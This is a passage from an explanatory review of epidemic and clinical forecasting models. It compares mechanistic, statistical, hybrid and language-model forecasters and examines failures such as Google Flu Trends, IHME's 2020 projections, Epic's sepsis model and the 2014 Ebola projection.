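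Every what-if estimate therefore depends on something staying the same. In *Causal Impact of Masks, Policies, Behavior on Early Covid-19 Pandemic* (2020), the researchers changed the sequence of policies in each US state and assumed that every other relationship in their model stayed the same, including how people respond to news of rising cases. They call this assumption strong but necessary. They also separate a policy's direct effect from its effect through people's behaviour and from a dynamic effect that develops over time. As an example of the dynamic effect, if masks reduce cases, people may relax and meet more, which would cancel part of the benefit.

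### Estimating the effect of a past policy with a foundation model

Black-box models can still help evaluate a policy that is already in place. The analyst gives the model only data from before the policy began, has it forecast the following months, and treats the forecast as what would have happened without the policy. The difference between the forecast and the actual figures is the estimated effect.

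In *Foundation models for time series forecasting and policy evaluation*, Kalahasti, Faucher and colleagues used models with no special training on epidemics to estimate the effects of tighter restrictions in Italy during the 2021 Alpha variant surge and of the 2023 RSV immunisation campaign in Paris. The fuller version of the study, *Foundation time series models for forecasting and policy evaluation*, compares five models and uses simulated epidemics as a check. One of the five, TabPFN-TS, estimated policy effects that matched those of an independent epidemiological study.

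This shows that what-if questions do not always require transmission equations. But the causal reasoning comes from the design of the comparison, and it holds only if nothing else that mattered changed when the policy began.

Suppose a model forecasts 1,000 infant admissions for RSV without immunisation, and only 600 occur. The estimated reduction is 40%. But RSV seasons vary, and if there would have been only 750 admissions this season without immunisation, the true reduction is 20%. A comparison group can reveal the error. If admissions among older children who weren't offered immunisation were 25% below their forecast, the season was probably mild.

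The effect of Italy's restrictions is harder to estimate than that of immunisation. Alpha spread more easily than earlier variants, so a model trained mostly on earlier data might underestimate how many cases would have occurred without restrictions, and the analyst would then underestimate their benefit. Voluntary caution would cause the opposite error, because the analyst would attribute its effect to the restrictions. A match with one independent study is encouraging, but two methods can agree because they share an assumption.

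The method also works only for a policy that has already been tried somewhere. A department that has never recommended masks in care homes has no "after" period to compare with the forecast. It could use results from another state, but it would have to assume that the effect transfers.

### How well mechanistic models withstand distribution shift

*Distribution shift* is a change in conditions that makes new data no longer resemble the data a model was fitted to. A new variant, a lockdown or a change in who gets tested can cause it. Advocates often argue that mechanistic models cope better with such shifts because infection and recovery continue to work in the same way. In the city from the earlier examples, where infections grow by 10% a day, a modeller who knows that contacts will fall by 40% can forecast a decline before it appears in the data. Without knowing about the cut, the modeller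 would forecast continued growth with either type of model.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *SL-BiLEM*, tested the claim with a hybrid that puts people's behaviour inside an SEIR model. Its transmission rate on day *t* is

$$\beta(t) = \beta_0\,(1-\rho_p s_t)(1-\rho_m a_t)(1-\rho_c c_t)$$

Here β<sub>0</sub> is the rate with no precautions, *s* is the strictness of official measures, *a* is the amount of alarming news and *c* is how cautious people have become. The last three range from 0 to 1. Each ρ sets the largest reduction its factor can cause. A small neural network learns *c* from recent cases and *s*. Wang and colleagues require that caution never fall as the risk rises, and they limit how much caution's effect on transmission can change from day to day.

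They trained several models on 20 days with only mild measures, whose strictness was at most 0.3. The models then forecast the next 15 days, when a lockdown with a strictness of 0.9 began. The table gives root-mean-square errors, so lower is better.

| Model | Type | Error under ordinary conditions | Error under sudden lockdown | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCN | Neural network | 7.32 | 90.9 | 1,142% |
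| Prophet | Statistical | 10.76 | 59.2 | 450% |
| EARTH | Hybrid | 8.85 | 34.2 | 287% |
| SEIR with a drop in transmission at the lockdown | Mechanistic | 9.95 | 21.9 | 120% |
| SL-BiLEM | Hybrid | 7.12 | 10.9 | 53% |

Wang and colleagues summarise this as a 53% increase, compared with 1,142% "for neural baselines", but the larger figure comes from one network in one test. The errors under ordinary conditions are identical to those for an outbreak in Illinois schools, where the measures had strictness scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 or 1.0. The lockdown's score of 0.9 is not one of these, so the lockdown was probably simulated. If the simulation used transmission equations similar to those in some of the models, it would have favoured those models.

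The two best models both included the lockdown, which gave them an advantage besides their equations. The comparison has no SEIR model without the lockdown, so it can't separate the benefit of the equations from the benefit of including the lockdown. Under ordinary conditions in the Illinois schools, an SEIR model with a constant transmission rate had an error of 22.46, about three times that of the neural network. The two systems that Rama and colleagues tested in London also had transmission equations but no lockdown, and both did worse than carrying the last value forward.

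Even when forecasters know how strict a lockdown will be, its effect on transmission is uncertain. With SL-BiLEM's default limit of 0.5 for official measures, raising the strictness from 0.3 to 0.9 cuts transmission by 35%. Wang and colleagues consider limits from 0.2 to 0.8, which would give cuts of 13% and 63%. Twenty days of data under mild measures provide little evidence about which limit is right, so the lockdown forecast depends largely on the assumed limit and on the formula's assumption that the effect increases linearly with strictness.

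The same assumption affects the model's what-if estimates. In a scenario based on the cruise ship *Diamond Princess*, SL-BiLEM estimates 184% more cases without quarantine. But the ship's data start on 5 February 2020, the day quarantine began, so there is no earlier period to compare against. Wang and colleagues also tested the method on 27 simulated problems from an agent-based model, where the true effects were known. Every estimate was within 15% of the true effect, and every 95% range contained it. But in a separate analysis, changing the basic transmission rate by 20% changed the estimated effects by as much as 114%. The ranking of policies stayed the same in 95% of those runs, so the model is more useful for choosing between measures than for predicting how many cases each would prevent.

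Mechanistic models can therefore handle a change in conditions if the modeller knows it is coming, represents it in the equations and has a reasonable estimate of its size. Officials often have that information about their own restrictions, but rarely about a new variant.

### Adapting to a new variant

A model can still adjust to an unforeseen shift by using its early errors. EpiEvolve, the language-model system that stores the outcomes of its earlier forecasts, does this without retraining. Each week it retrieves eight similar past cases, giving less weight to those from before the latest shift. Once the outcome is known, the language model writes a sentence about what the forecast should have taken into account, and the software turns recurring errors into rules. The system registers a new shift when a different variant becomes dominant or when average errors rise well above their usual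 level.

In June 2022, for example, Florida's hospital admissions had been stable or falling for five weeks while the BA.5 variant was spreading. Without the memory, the language model forecast that admissions would stay stable. EpiEvolve retrieved a record of a recent rise in Georgia and a rule that a new variant often ends a stable period when vaccination is below 75%, and it correctly forecast a moderate increase.

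Lu and colleagues tested EpiEvolve on 81 weeks of COVID-19 data from the 50 US states, from June 2021 to December 2022. Each forecast placed the trend in hospital admissions in one of five categories, from a substantial decrease to a substantial increase. The comparison models used the design of PandemicLLM, which EpiEvolve builds on, and all were trained only on data up to May 2021.

| Period | PandemicLLM, unchanged | PandemicLLM, retrained as data arrived | EpiEvolve |
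|---|---|---|---|
| Late Alpha to Delta | 58.7% correct | 58.7% correct | 62.4% correct |
| Omicron BA.1 | 71.3% | 70.0% | 75.1% |
| Omicron BA.2 | 64.2% | 62.5% | 68.7% |
| Omicron BA.5 | 43.1% | 46.0% | 56.3% |
| Omicron BQ.1 | 45.6% | 49.0% | 58.2% |
| **All weeks** | **56.1%** | **56.6%** | **62.9%** |

The memory helped most in the last two periods, when the original training data were oldest. Retraining helped surprisingly little. After a change of variant, EpiEvolve took an average of two weeks to recover and the unchanged model took five. Lu and colleagues measured recovery against each model's own later accuracy, so a model could appear to recover quickly if its accuracy stayed low. That wasn't the case for EpiEvolve, but it was still less accurate under BA.5 than under BA.2.

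The comparison with the COVID-19 hub's ensemble, which got 32.5% right, is much less convincing. The hub's forecasts were numerical, and Lu and colleagues converted them to categories by sorting each forecast's 23 quantiles into the five categories and choosing the category that held the most. The ensemble scored 13.9% for BA.5, below the 20% that random guessing among five categories would average, which suggests a problem with the conversion.

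The test may also be easier than forecasting a real pandemic. EpiEvolve's language model, Qwen3, came out in 2025, so its training text probably included accounts of the 2022 waves. The results cover only the direction of admissions, but planning beds requires their number. A two-week recovery is also slow for a hospital when admissions are doubling every week.

If another country has already measured how fast a variant spreads, a mechanistic modeller can raise the transmission rate or lower the assumed immunity and project the effect before errors appear in local forecasts. Without such measurements, the modeller has to use those errors to correct the model, as with a black-box model.

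### How well scenario projections have held up

The longest test of projections made months ahead comes from the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub. Since December 2020, several teams, most of them using mechanistic models, have projected the same scenarios for the hub. Emily Howerton and colleagues evaluated the hub in 2023, when it had produced nearly 1.8 million state and national projections.

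A projection can miss because its scenario never happened or because the model was wrong about what the scenario would lead to. Howerton and colleagues assessed these separately. The scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average, until an unexpected variant made their assumptions obsolete. While the assumptions held, the combined projections' uncertainty intervals contained the observed values about as often as they should have. A linear pool, which preserves the disagreement between models, was more reliable than any single model.

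This is good evidence that transmission models can support planning well beyond the four weeks that forecast hubs usually score. But evaluators could tell only afterwards in which weeks the models' assumptions had been valid. A hospital using a projection in October couldn't know whether a new variant would invalidate it in November or in March.

The evaluation also tests projected totals better than it tests projected policy effects. Suppose a model projects 900 admissions with a vaccination campaign and 1,200 without one. The department runs the campaign and 900 people are admitted. The first projection was right, but nobody can tell whether the campaign prevented 300 admissions or 50, because nobody observed the winter without it. A better test would stagger the campaign across counties, with a lottery deciding which started first. Researchers could then compare the projected difference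 in admissions between early and late counties with the actual difference.

### Using several models to choose a policy

In 2023, Katriona Shea and colleagues described their method for using conflicting models to make a decision. Early in the pandemic, they had asked modelling teams when a mid-sized US county should reopen its workplaces. The teams first worked separately so that they wouldn't copy one another. They then discussed their results, found where they had interpreted the question differently, and revised their projections.

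The 17 models projected widely different numbers of infections but largely similar rankings of the strategies. In the combined results, up to half the county's population could be infected after a full reopening, and keeping workplaces restricted cut the median number of infections by 82%. No intermediate strategy gave both few infections and a short closure. The combined six-month projections were in line with what later happened in counties of similar size.

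Almost any transmission model will predict fewer infections from a stricter measure, so it is unsurprising that the models agree on the ranking. In both the five-day and ten-day versions of the city's epidemic, a 40% cut in contacts leads to fewer infections than no action, but it ends the epidemic in only one of them. A government weighing infections against lost jobs needs to know how large the benefit is, as well as which measure prevents more infections. With 17 models, officials can see how uncertain the size of the benefit is and check whether the closure would be worthwhile even under the least favourable model.

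### When a missing bed costs more than an idle one

For a decision that only responds to transmission, the hospital needs good probabilities, especially for the range of outcomes where mistakes cause large losses. Suppose each missing bed causes a loss of 9 units a week and each idle bed a loss of 1. The hospital has to choose one number of beds for a ten-week period in which it needs 100 beds in eight of the weeks and 160 in the other two.

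| Beds planned | Cost of idle beds | Cost of missing beds | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| 110 | 80 | 900 | 980 |
| 140 | 320 | 360 | 680 |
| 160 | 480 | 0 | 480 |

The average need is 112 beds, so a manager who planned for the average would choose something close to 110 and pay about twice as much as one who planned for 160. An extra bed saves 9 if the hospital needs it and wastes 1 if it doesn't. It is worth adding whenever the chance of needing it is above 10%, and here that chance is 20%. In general, the hospital should plan for the quantile

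$$\frac{\text{cost of a missing bed}}{\text{cost of a missing bed} + \text{cost of an idle bed}} = \frac{9}{9+1} = 0.9$$

Two models with the same median forecast of 100 beds can lead to different decisions. If one gives the surge a 5% chance, the hospital plans for 100 beds and pays 1,080. If the other gives it a 15% chance, the hospital plans for 160 and pays 480. Neither probability is quite right, but the second is correctly above 10%, the threshold for planning for 160 beds. For the same reason, the flu ensemble's failure to cover the late-December rise in 2025–26, which CDC reported, matters more to hospitals than its good average score.

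The weighted interval score includes the 90% quantile but averages it with 22 others. Aaron Gerding and colleagues proposed scoring forecasts by the decisions they lead to. In their version, an agency uses a forecast to divide a limited supply among several regions, aiming to leave as little need unmet as possible. This usually means giving each region the same chance of running short. After the outcome is known, the forecast's score depends on how much need that allocation left unmet.

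For example, suppose an agency divides 200 ventilators between two cities in proportion to their forecast need, and the cities turn out to need 120 and 80. One model forecast 100 for each city, and another forecast 60 and 40. The first model had smaller errors, but using its forecasts would leave the first city 20 ventilators short. The second model's forecasts were half the true figures, but using them would give each city what it needed.

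When Gerding and colleagues applied their score to forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions, it ranked the models very differently from WIS. The best forecast for dividing a fixed supply may still be a bad one for deciding how much to buy. An agency that relied on the second model, for example, would have bought 100 ventilators. An agency that makes the same decision every winter could score past forecasts by the losses it would have incurred by relying on them. It would need only the archived quantiles, the outcomes and an honest estimate of the harm a shortage does.

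### CDC's surge tool

In October 2026, the CDC launched a website that shows whether COVID-19, flu and RSV infections are growing in each state and in smaller areas of one or more counties. According to WSB-TV's *The CDC says it can now predict flu surges earlier than ever* (2026), the agency expects it to help officials plan for healthcare demand and direct resources, which are both responses to transmission.

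The tool is mainly a statistical model, with one transmission equation at the end. CDC's *Behind the Model* describes the method:

1. A *generalised additive model* fits smooth curves to daily emergency visits for the disease. It allows for late reports, the day of the week and changes in the total number of visits.
2. The model extends the curves two weeks ahead.
3. CDC shifts the results back by the average time from infection to visit, about five days for flu, to approximate current infections.
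4. The renewal equation compares each day's infections with the earlier ones that could have caused them, which gives Rt.

The model fits neighbouring areas together and gives more weight to places that many people commute between. A rise in visits in a large city can therefore raise the estimate for a small county nearby that has few visits. From 2022 to 2026, CDC used a more mechanistic model called EpiNow2, which estimated each state separately and would have been too slow for hundreds of smaller areas. In the 2024–25 season, the new model predicted visits one week ahead at least as well as EpiNow2.

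That comparison supports a more modest claim than CDC made at the launch, when it said the tool identifies peaks two to three weeks earlier than previous approaches for states and up to a week and a half earlier for communities. Assuming smooth curves makes the estimates more stable, but it could also make the tool slower to recognize a sudden turn.

CDC's *Current Epidemic Trends (Based on Rt)* labels an area "growing" when the probability that Rt is above 1 is over 90%, and "likely growing" when it is from 75% to 90%. It labels areas between 25% and 75% "not changing", which is misleading for some of them. An area with so few visits that Rt could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.5 would receive the same label as one where infections are level.

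The categories also leave out the number of patients, since they show only the direction of the trend. In October, flu in Missouri had a growth probability of over 99%, according to Halliburton (2026), in *CDC launches new respiratory virus tracker to predict local outbreaks*. Yet Missouri hospitals had admitted only 34 people with flu in the first week of the month. A hospital therefore still needs an admissions forecast before hiring staff. CDC advises using the trends alongside other measures.

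The tool is even less suited to choosing restrictions, although it reports a reproduction number. If infections grow by 5% a day and each infection occurs 3.5 days after the one that caused it, Rt is about 1.19. With a gap of seven days, it would be 1.41. The tool would report "growing" either way, so it works for its purpose even if the assumed gap is somewhat wrong. But an official calculating how far contacts must fall to stop the growth would get 16% in one case and 29% in the other. The tool also cannot distinguish a rise due to waning immunity from one due to a new variant, and a change in how readily people go to an emergency department could look like a change in transmission.

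### Matching the model to the decision

A department will often need more than one kind of model in the same winter, as its decisions and data change. If it has long enough records of past forecast performance, it should rely on those rather than on the general pattern in the table.

| Decision | Data available | Time horizon | Model to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which areas to prepare first | Daily emergency visits | Now to 2 weeks | Statistical model of current trends, such as CDC's tool |
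| Beds and staff for a familiar disease | Several seasons of reports | 1–4 weeks | Ensemble of any families with a good real-time record, read at the quantile that fits the costs |
| Beds and staff after an announced restriction | Case counts and an outside estimate of the restriction's effect | 2–8 weeks | Mechanistic or hybrid model that includes the restriction |
| Beds and staff for a new disease | A few weeks of counts and early patient studies | 1–4 weeks | Simple statistical model beside a mechanistic one with wide ranges |
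| Extra wards for the winter | Past seasons, antibody surveys and expected vaccination | 3–6 months | Pooled scenario projections from several mechanistic models |
| Closures, masks or a vaccination campaign | Measured infectious period, contact surveys and trials of the measure | Weeks to months | Several mechanistic models, compared on both the ranking and the size of effects |
| The same measures, with little beyond case counts | Case counts and values borrowed from related diseases | Weeks to months | Mechanistic models with wide ranges, while the agency collects the missing measurements |
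| Whether to continue an existing policy | A long series from before the policy and an unaffected comparison group | Looking back over months | Statistical or foundation model to estimate what would have happened without it |

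## Cases in which forecasts misled officials and clinicians

A health department can choose a suitable type of model and still be misled by its results. The best-known failures in health forecasting involved secret formulas, a published curve and transmission models whose assumptions anyone could read. Some of these models were wrong, while others produced projections for particular conditions that people mistook for forecasts of what was going to happen.

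### Google Flu Trends

In November 2008, Google launched Flu Trends, which estimated current flu activity in the United States from people's web searches. The CDC's figures on doctor visits for flu-like illness came out one to two weeks late, while Google's estimates took about a day. Google's software picked the 45 searches that best tracked the CDC's figures from the 50 million most common searches between 2003 and 2007. A linear regression then used the volume of those searches to estimate the percentage of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The model was simple, but it was a black box to everyone outside Google because the company never published the 45 search terms.

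*Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared the model's estimates with ten seasons of official data. The model closely matched the years it was fitted to but missed the first wave of the H1N1 flu pandemic in spring 2009. It estimated only 3% of the national excess in flu-like illness (the amount above the seasonal norm). Google then revised the model using data from the pandemic's first 20 weeks. In the winter of 2012–13, the revised model's estimate of the excess was 2.7 times the official figure nationally and almost three times the official figure in New York City.

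The failure in 2009 probably came from the way the software chose search terms. Because it compared 50 million terms with only 1,152 official figures, many terms matched by chance. Others matched because they were also common in winter, and the developers had to remove searches about high-school basketball by hand. The finished model still relied partly on searches that were common in winter, and the pandemic began in spring.

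Google's flu estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. News about a bad flu season probably led healthy people to search for flu, but the overestimates lasted far longer than any media scare. During that time, Google also started suggesting related searches and showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could increase flu searches even if no more people were ill.

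Checking R², a common measure of fit, would not have revealed the problem. Google's weekly estimates for 2012–13 had an R² of 0.90 with the official national figures. R² here measures only how closely two series rise and fall together, so estimates that were always 2.7 times the official figures would have an R² of 1.

Health agencies could check Google's estimates against the CDC's figures within two weeks. They could also use a simple model based on the CDC's late reports, which had about a third less error than Google's estimates. Combining those reports with Google's estimates cut Google's error by more than half. Olson and colleagues mention that researchers used Google's estimates in their own flu forecasts. There is no well-documented case of a health agency making a harmful decision because of the estimates. Google stopped publishing them in 2015, according to *Social media*, a review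 of outbreak surveillance.

### The IHME model of spring 2020

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, released its first COVID-19 model on 26 March 2020. The model didn't represent transmission. According to KQED's *Coronavirus Model Used by Trump Administration to Guide Reopening Is Flawed*, IHME took the rise and fall of deaths in Wuhan, and later in 19 Italian and Spanish cities, and worked out where US data fell on that curve. In the original version, the total death rate by day *t* was

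$$D(t) = \frac{p}{2}\Big[1 + \operatorname{erf}\big(\alpha(t-\tau)\big)\Big]$$

Here *p* is the final death rate, τ is the day of the peak, α sets the steepness, and erf is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. Daily deaths therefore form a symmetrical bell curve. If they take three weeks to climb from 100 to a peak of 1,000, they must fall back to 100 over the next three weeks.

Wuhan, Italy and Spain had all locked down, so the curve already included the effect of strict measures. IHME stated that its US forecast assumed similar measures, with every state that lacked full restrictions imposing them within seven days and all states keeping them until 1 June. But KCUR (2020) pointed out at the time that some governors had issued no strict rules and that the federal guidelines ran only to 30 April.

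The White House used IHME's model both to argue for restrictions and to plan their end. On 31 March, White House response coordinator Deborah Birx said that 100,000 to 200,000 Americans could die even with distancing. Michigan Public (2020) singled out IHME's model among those behind the warning. Birx also used the model to help persuade President Trump to extend distancing to 30 April, according to Nautilus' *Be Wary of a Model That Shows a Decline in COVID-19 Deaths*. In early April, IHME lowered its projection to about 60,000 deaths. Trump "latched onto" the new figure, according to a Politico report summarised in KFF Health News' *Administration latched onto model that predicted far rosier outbreak outcome*. KQED reported that the projections were influencing plans to reopen the country.

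| Date of projection | Projected US deaths by about early August | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | 81,114 | 38,242 to 162,106 |
| Mid-April | 68,000 | 30,188 to 175,965 |
| 4 May, new method | 134,475 | 95,092 to 242,890 |
| 12 May, new method | 147,040 | 113,182 to 226,971 |

The country passed 100,000 deaths before the end of May and 150,000 before 4 August. All four ranges included the August total, but public discussion focused on the central estimates.

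Schroeder (2021), in *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions*, argues that critics misread IHME's model. According to the heading on IHME's website, the projections assumed full social distancing through May, so 60,000 was the expected toll if the whole country took the strictest measures for two months. On this reading, the actual toll can't prove the model wrong, and the figure should have alarmed people because it described a best case. Schroeder also considers it a misuse to cite the model in support of shorter, looser measures, since IHME had projected only one scenario. But IHME added to the confusion when its director, Christopher Murray, defended the work by saying, "We were willing to make a forecast."

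Schroeder's defence doesn't apply to the model's errors one day ahead, because deaths lag infections by weeks and tomorrow's deaths hardly depend on whether a governor closes schools next week. Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020) checked these next-day predictions state by state in *Learning as We Go*. On the first four days they examined, the 95% ranges contained the actual count in only 27%, 33%, 24% and 49% of states. Coverage rose to between 74% and 100% in April, but mainly because IHME had made the ranges much wider, and the central predictions didn't improve.

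Some of this error probably came from how deaths were reported, since counts often drop over a weekend and catch up afterwards. On Monday 30 March, reported deaths were below IHME's predicted range in 47% of states, and on Tuesday they were above it in 51%. A range for daily reported deaths should allow for this pattern, but IHME's didn't, and a hospital manager had no way of knowing that.

On 4 May, IHME (2020) announced a hybrid that combined its earlier model with a transmission model, and said it could predict a resurgence if states relaxed their restrictions. GeekWire's *COVID-19 death projection* reported that the projected number of deaths by early August had risen to 134,475, from 72,433 a few days earlier. By 12 May, IHME had raised the projection again and extended the hybrid to all the countries it covered. The new national totals were much closer to the outcome than the earlier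 ones. However, Marchant and colleagues found that a major revision in early May narrowed the prediction ranges again, and the share of next-day outcomes that fell within them dropped to 45%. They had only four days of results after that revision, starting on a Saturday, so this is weak evidence about the new method.

Transmission equations would not have guaranteed a better forecast in April. KQED also described an SEIR model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that predicted total US cases would level off at about 600,000 that week. The count was then 650,000, and KQED called the model "pretty much on the money". By the end of May, the country had about 1.8 million cases. *A Case Study in Model Failure?* (2020) compared four models' predictions of daily deaths in New York State between late March and early June. None was clearly more accurate than the others, and only 10.2% of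 the predictions came within 10% of the actual figure.

### Case forecasts that the CDC withdrew

From April 2020, the CDC published weekly summaries of the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's forecasts, and its director occasionally used them in public briefings. On 22 December 2021, as the Omicron variant spread, the agency stopped publishing the case forecasts because they were unreliable, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

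*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 24 teams' forecasts of cases one to four weeks ahead. Most models beat a simple baseline overall. But when cases were climbing in the winter of 2020 and during the Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell within the forecasts' 95% ranges. A hospital that relied on those ranges would have been least prepared when cases were rising.

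These forecasts came from mechanistic, statistical and machine-learning models, so their failure isn't evidence against any one type of model. The hub's scoring let the CDC see the problem and act on it, but the agency didn't withdraw the forecasts until about a year after the winter wave in which coverage fell sharply.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospital models usually fail less publicly. In 2018, the medical-records company Epic released a model that scored patients every 15 minutes on their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model was a penalised logistic regression, which adds up weighted patient data, but Epic kept the formula proprietary.

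*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis despite raising alerts in 18% of all stays.

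The Epic sepsis model also performed poorly outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies covering 922,754 cases and found an AUC of 0.65, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. Performance varied widely between hospitals and was worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

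Epic's figures differed partly because the company defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which are an imprecise guide to whether and when a patient had sepsis. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a high score could simply reflect that suspicion.

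According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it would produce fewer false alarms. A higher threshold does reduce false alarms, but it also misses more patients, and it doesn't change the AUC, which summarizes performance across all possible thresholds.

In 2022, Epic released a second version that uses boosted trees and lets each hospital retrain the model on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The last row of the table uses the threshold at which each version catches 60% of sepsis cases.

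| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The less interpretable version performed better at every site. Epic had also addressed earlier criticisms of its method, so the trees alone may not explain the improvement. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across sites, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more patients than it expected. At Michigan, the evaluation had to exclude 30% of sepsis cases because those patients became septic within an hour, before the blood count the model needs was available.

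The new version looks much weaker when the test resembles what a nurse sees. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran it silently on 31,951 hospital stays around Boston. They first used the common method, which takes each patient's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest of the whole stay. This gave an AUC of 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

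Hospitals often silence repeat alerts to spare their staff, and Wong and colleagues recommend this. But when Tuttle and colleagues muted alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUC dropped to 0.53. An early false alarm can mute a later, correct one. The hospitals in Tuttle and colleagues' study used the version of the model without local retraining, which probably made the results worse. Wong and colleagues tested retrained versions and found hourly-style AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 over 12 hours, but staff would still face 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis in that time.

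As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first. The evidence shows that hospitals relied on a much weaker tool than they had reason to expect, but neither of the 2026 studies measured whether the alerts helped or harmed patients.

### The Ebola projection of 2014

In September 2014, Martin Meltzer and colleagues at the CDC projected the course of the Ebola epidemic in Liberia and Sierra Leone. Their transmission model, a spreadsheet that anyone could download, divided patients into those in treatment units, those isolated at home and those not isolated, with the last group infecting the most people. The model projected that if nothing changed, the two countries would have about 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015. The team multiplied this by 2.5 to allow for unreported cases, and the resulting figure of 1.4 million made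 headlines.

By that date, the two countries had reported about 19,000 cases. The comparable projection, which also excluded unreported cases, was 550,000, almost 30 times too high.

The 1.4 million figure assumed that no action would be taken. The same paper projected that the epidemic would be almost over by 20 January if about 70% of patients were in treatment units or safely isolated by late December. Tom Frieden, then the CDC's director, said he didn't expect the worst case. The agency used the projection to argue for a rapid increase in aid, and many news reports presented the 1.4 million as a prediction.

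A small error in estimated transmission became a large error in the projection. Meltzer and colleagues estimated that cases in Liberia were doubling every 15 to 20 days. A doubling time of 20 days multiplies cases by about 150 over the roughly 145 days from late August to 20 January, while one of 15 days multiplies them by about 800. Any change in behaviour that reduced transmission would make the projection far too high within a couple of months.

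The response to the warning can be only part of the reason the forecast proved too high, because Liberia's cases started to fall before most of the new foreign-built treatment units had opened. By then, communities had begun to isolate the sick and bury the dead more safely. The *New York Times* reported in April 2015 that nine of the 11 treatment units built by the US military had never had an Ebola patient. Building clinics that stay empty wastes resources, but having too few beds in a growing epidemic does much more harm.

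### England's second lockdown

On 31 October 2020, Boris Johnson announced a second lockdown for England. At the same press conference, the government's scientific advisers showed a chart of possible winter deaths if the country took no further action. The highest of its four curves, from a transmission model by Public Health England and Cambridge University, reached about 4,000 deaths a day in December. Deaths in the first wave had peaked at around 1,000 a day.

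The curve was about three weeks old and left out the regional restrictions England had introduced in mid-October. It also implied about 1,000 deaths a day by the start of November, when the true average was between 200 and 300. The Cambridge team had already produced newer, lower estimates. Within days, the UK's statistics regulator criticised the government for using figures without publishing the data and assumptions behind them.

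Nobody can test the December figure, because the lockdown began on 5 November. But the first weeks of a no-action scenario can be tested as a forecast, since new measures take time to affect deaths. Anyone with that day's death count could have seen that the top curve was already three to five times too high. The three other groups' lower curves might still have justified the lockdown, since they also exceeded the spring peak.

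### What caused the errors

Each case combined several problems, and being hard to read was rarely the main one.

| Case | Kind of model | Main causes of error | Would readable parameters have exposed it sooner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | Statistical, secret | Chance matches, changes in searching | Partly, through the list of search terms |
| IHME, spring 2020 | Statistical, published | Unrealistic assumption, narrow daily ranges, scenario read as forecast | Yes, and critics objected within weeks |
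| Withdrawn case forecasts | All families | Ranges too narrow when cases were rising | Probably not; scoring exposed it |
| Epic, first version | Statistical, secret | Poor definition of sepsis, antibiotics as an input | Probably, but outside testing exposed it |
| Ebola, 2014 | Mechanistic, published | Changed behaviour, scenario reported as forecast | The assumption was visible from the start |
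| England, autumn 2020 | Mechanistic | Stale data, scenario read as forecast | No; current deaths exposed it |

None of the six failures involved a neural network or another model too complex to follow. Google Flu Trends and Epic's first model were regressions that their owners kept secret. Publishing them would have helped, which supports Rudin's objection to proprietary models in high-stakes decisions. A doctor who saw antibiotic orders in Epic's formula would have recognised the problem at once. The formula wouldn't have shown the billing codes, though, because they defined the outcome the model was trained to predict. To discover that, hospitals needed Epic's documentation or a test on their own patients.

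People who can read a model also may not act on what they find. Google's developers saw the basketball searches and deleted them, but kept the method that had selected them. Epidemiologists criticized IHME's assumptions in April 2020, but the White House kept citing the results. Still, being able to read the assumptions made it easier for critics to say what was wrong and what should replace it. They asked for a model that represented transmission, and IHME added one a few weeks later.

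Users of a complex model have less information for judging its predictions. Mangalam and Kiyono describe a clinician whose software flags a patient who looks stable. The software may have detected early signs of decline, or the patient's medicines may just resemble those of past sepsis patients. The clinician can't tell which, and so has to obey the alert or ignore it. Doctors are more likely to face this problem with the second version of Epic's model, which has 66 inputs and many decision trees, than with a published regression.

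A mechanistic model can fail under distribution shift when people change their behaviour, even if it has a parameter for that behaviour. The University of Illinois reopened its campus in autumn 2020 with the help of a transmission model that simulated individual students and allowed for some risky behaviour. Nearly 800 students soon tested positive, more than the model had projected by Thanksgiving, and the university suspended nonessential activities. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Hard Lessons of Modeling the Coronavirus Pandemic* (2021), the modellers hadn't expected students who knew they were infected to go to parties. Anyone could have questioned the quarantine assumption in advance, but the right value for it became clear only after students had broken quarantine.

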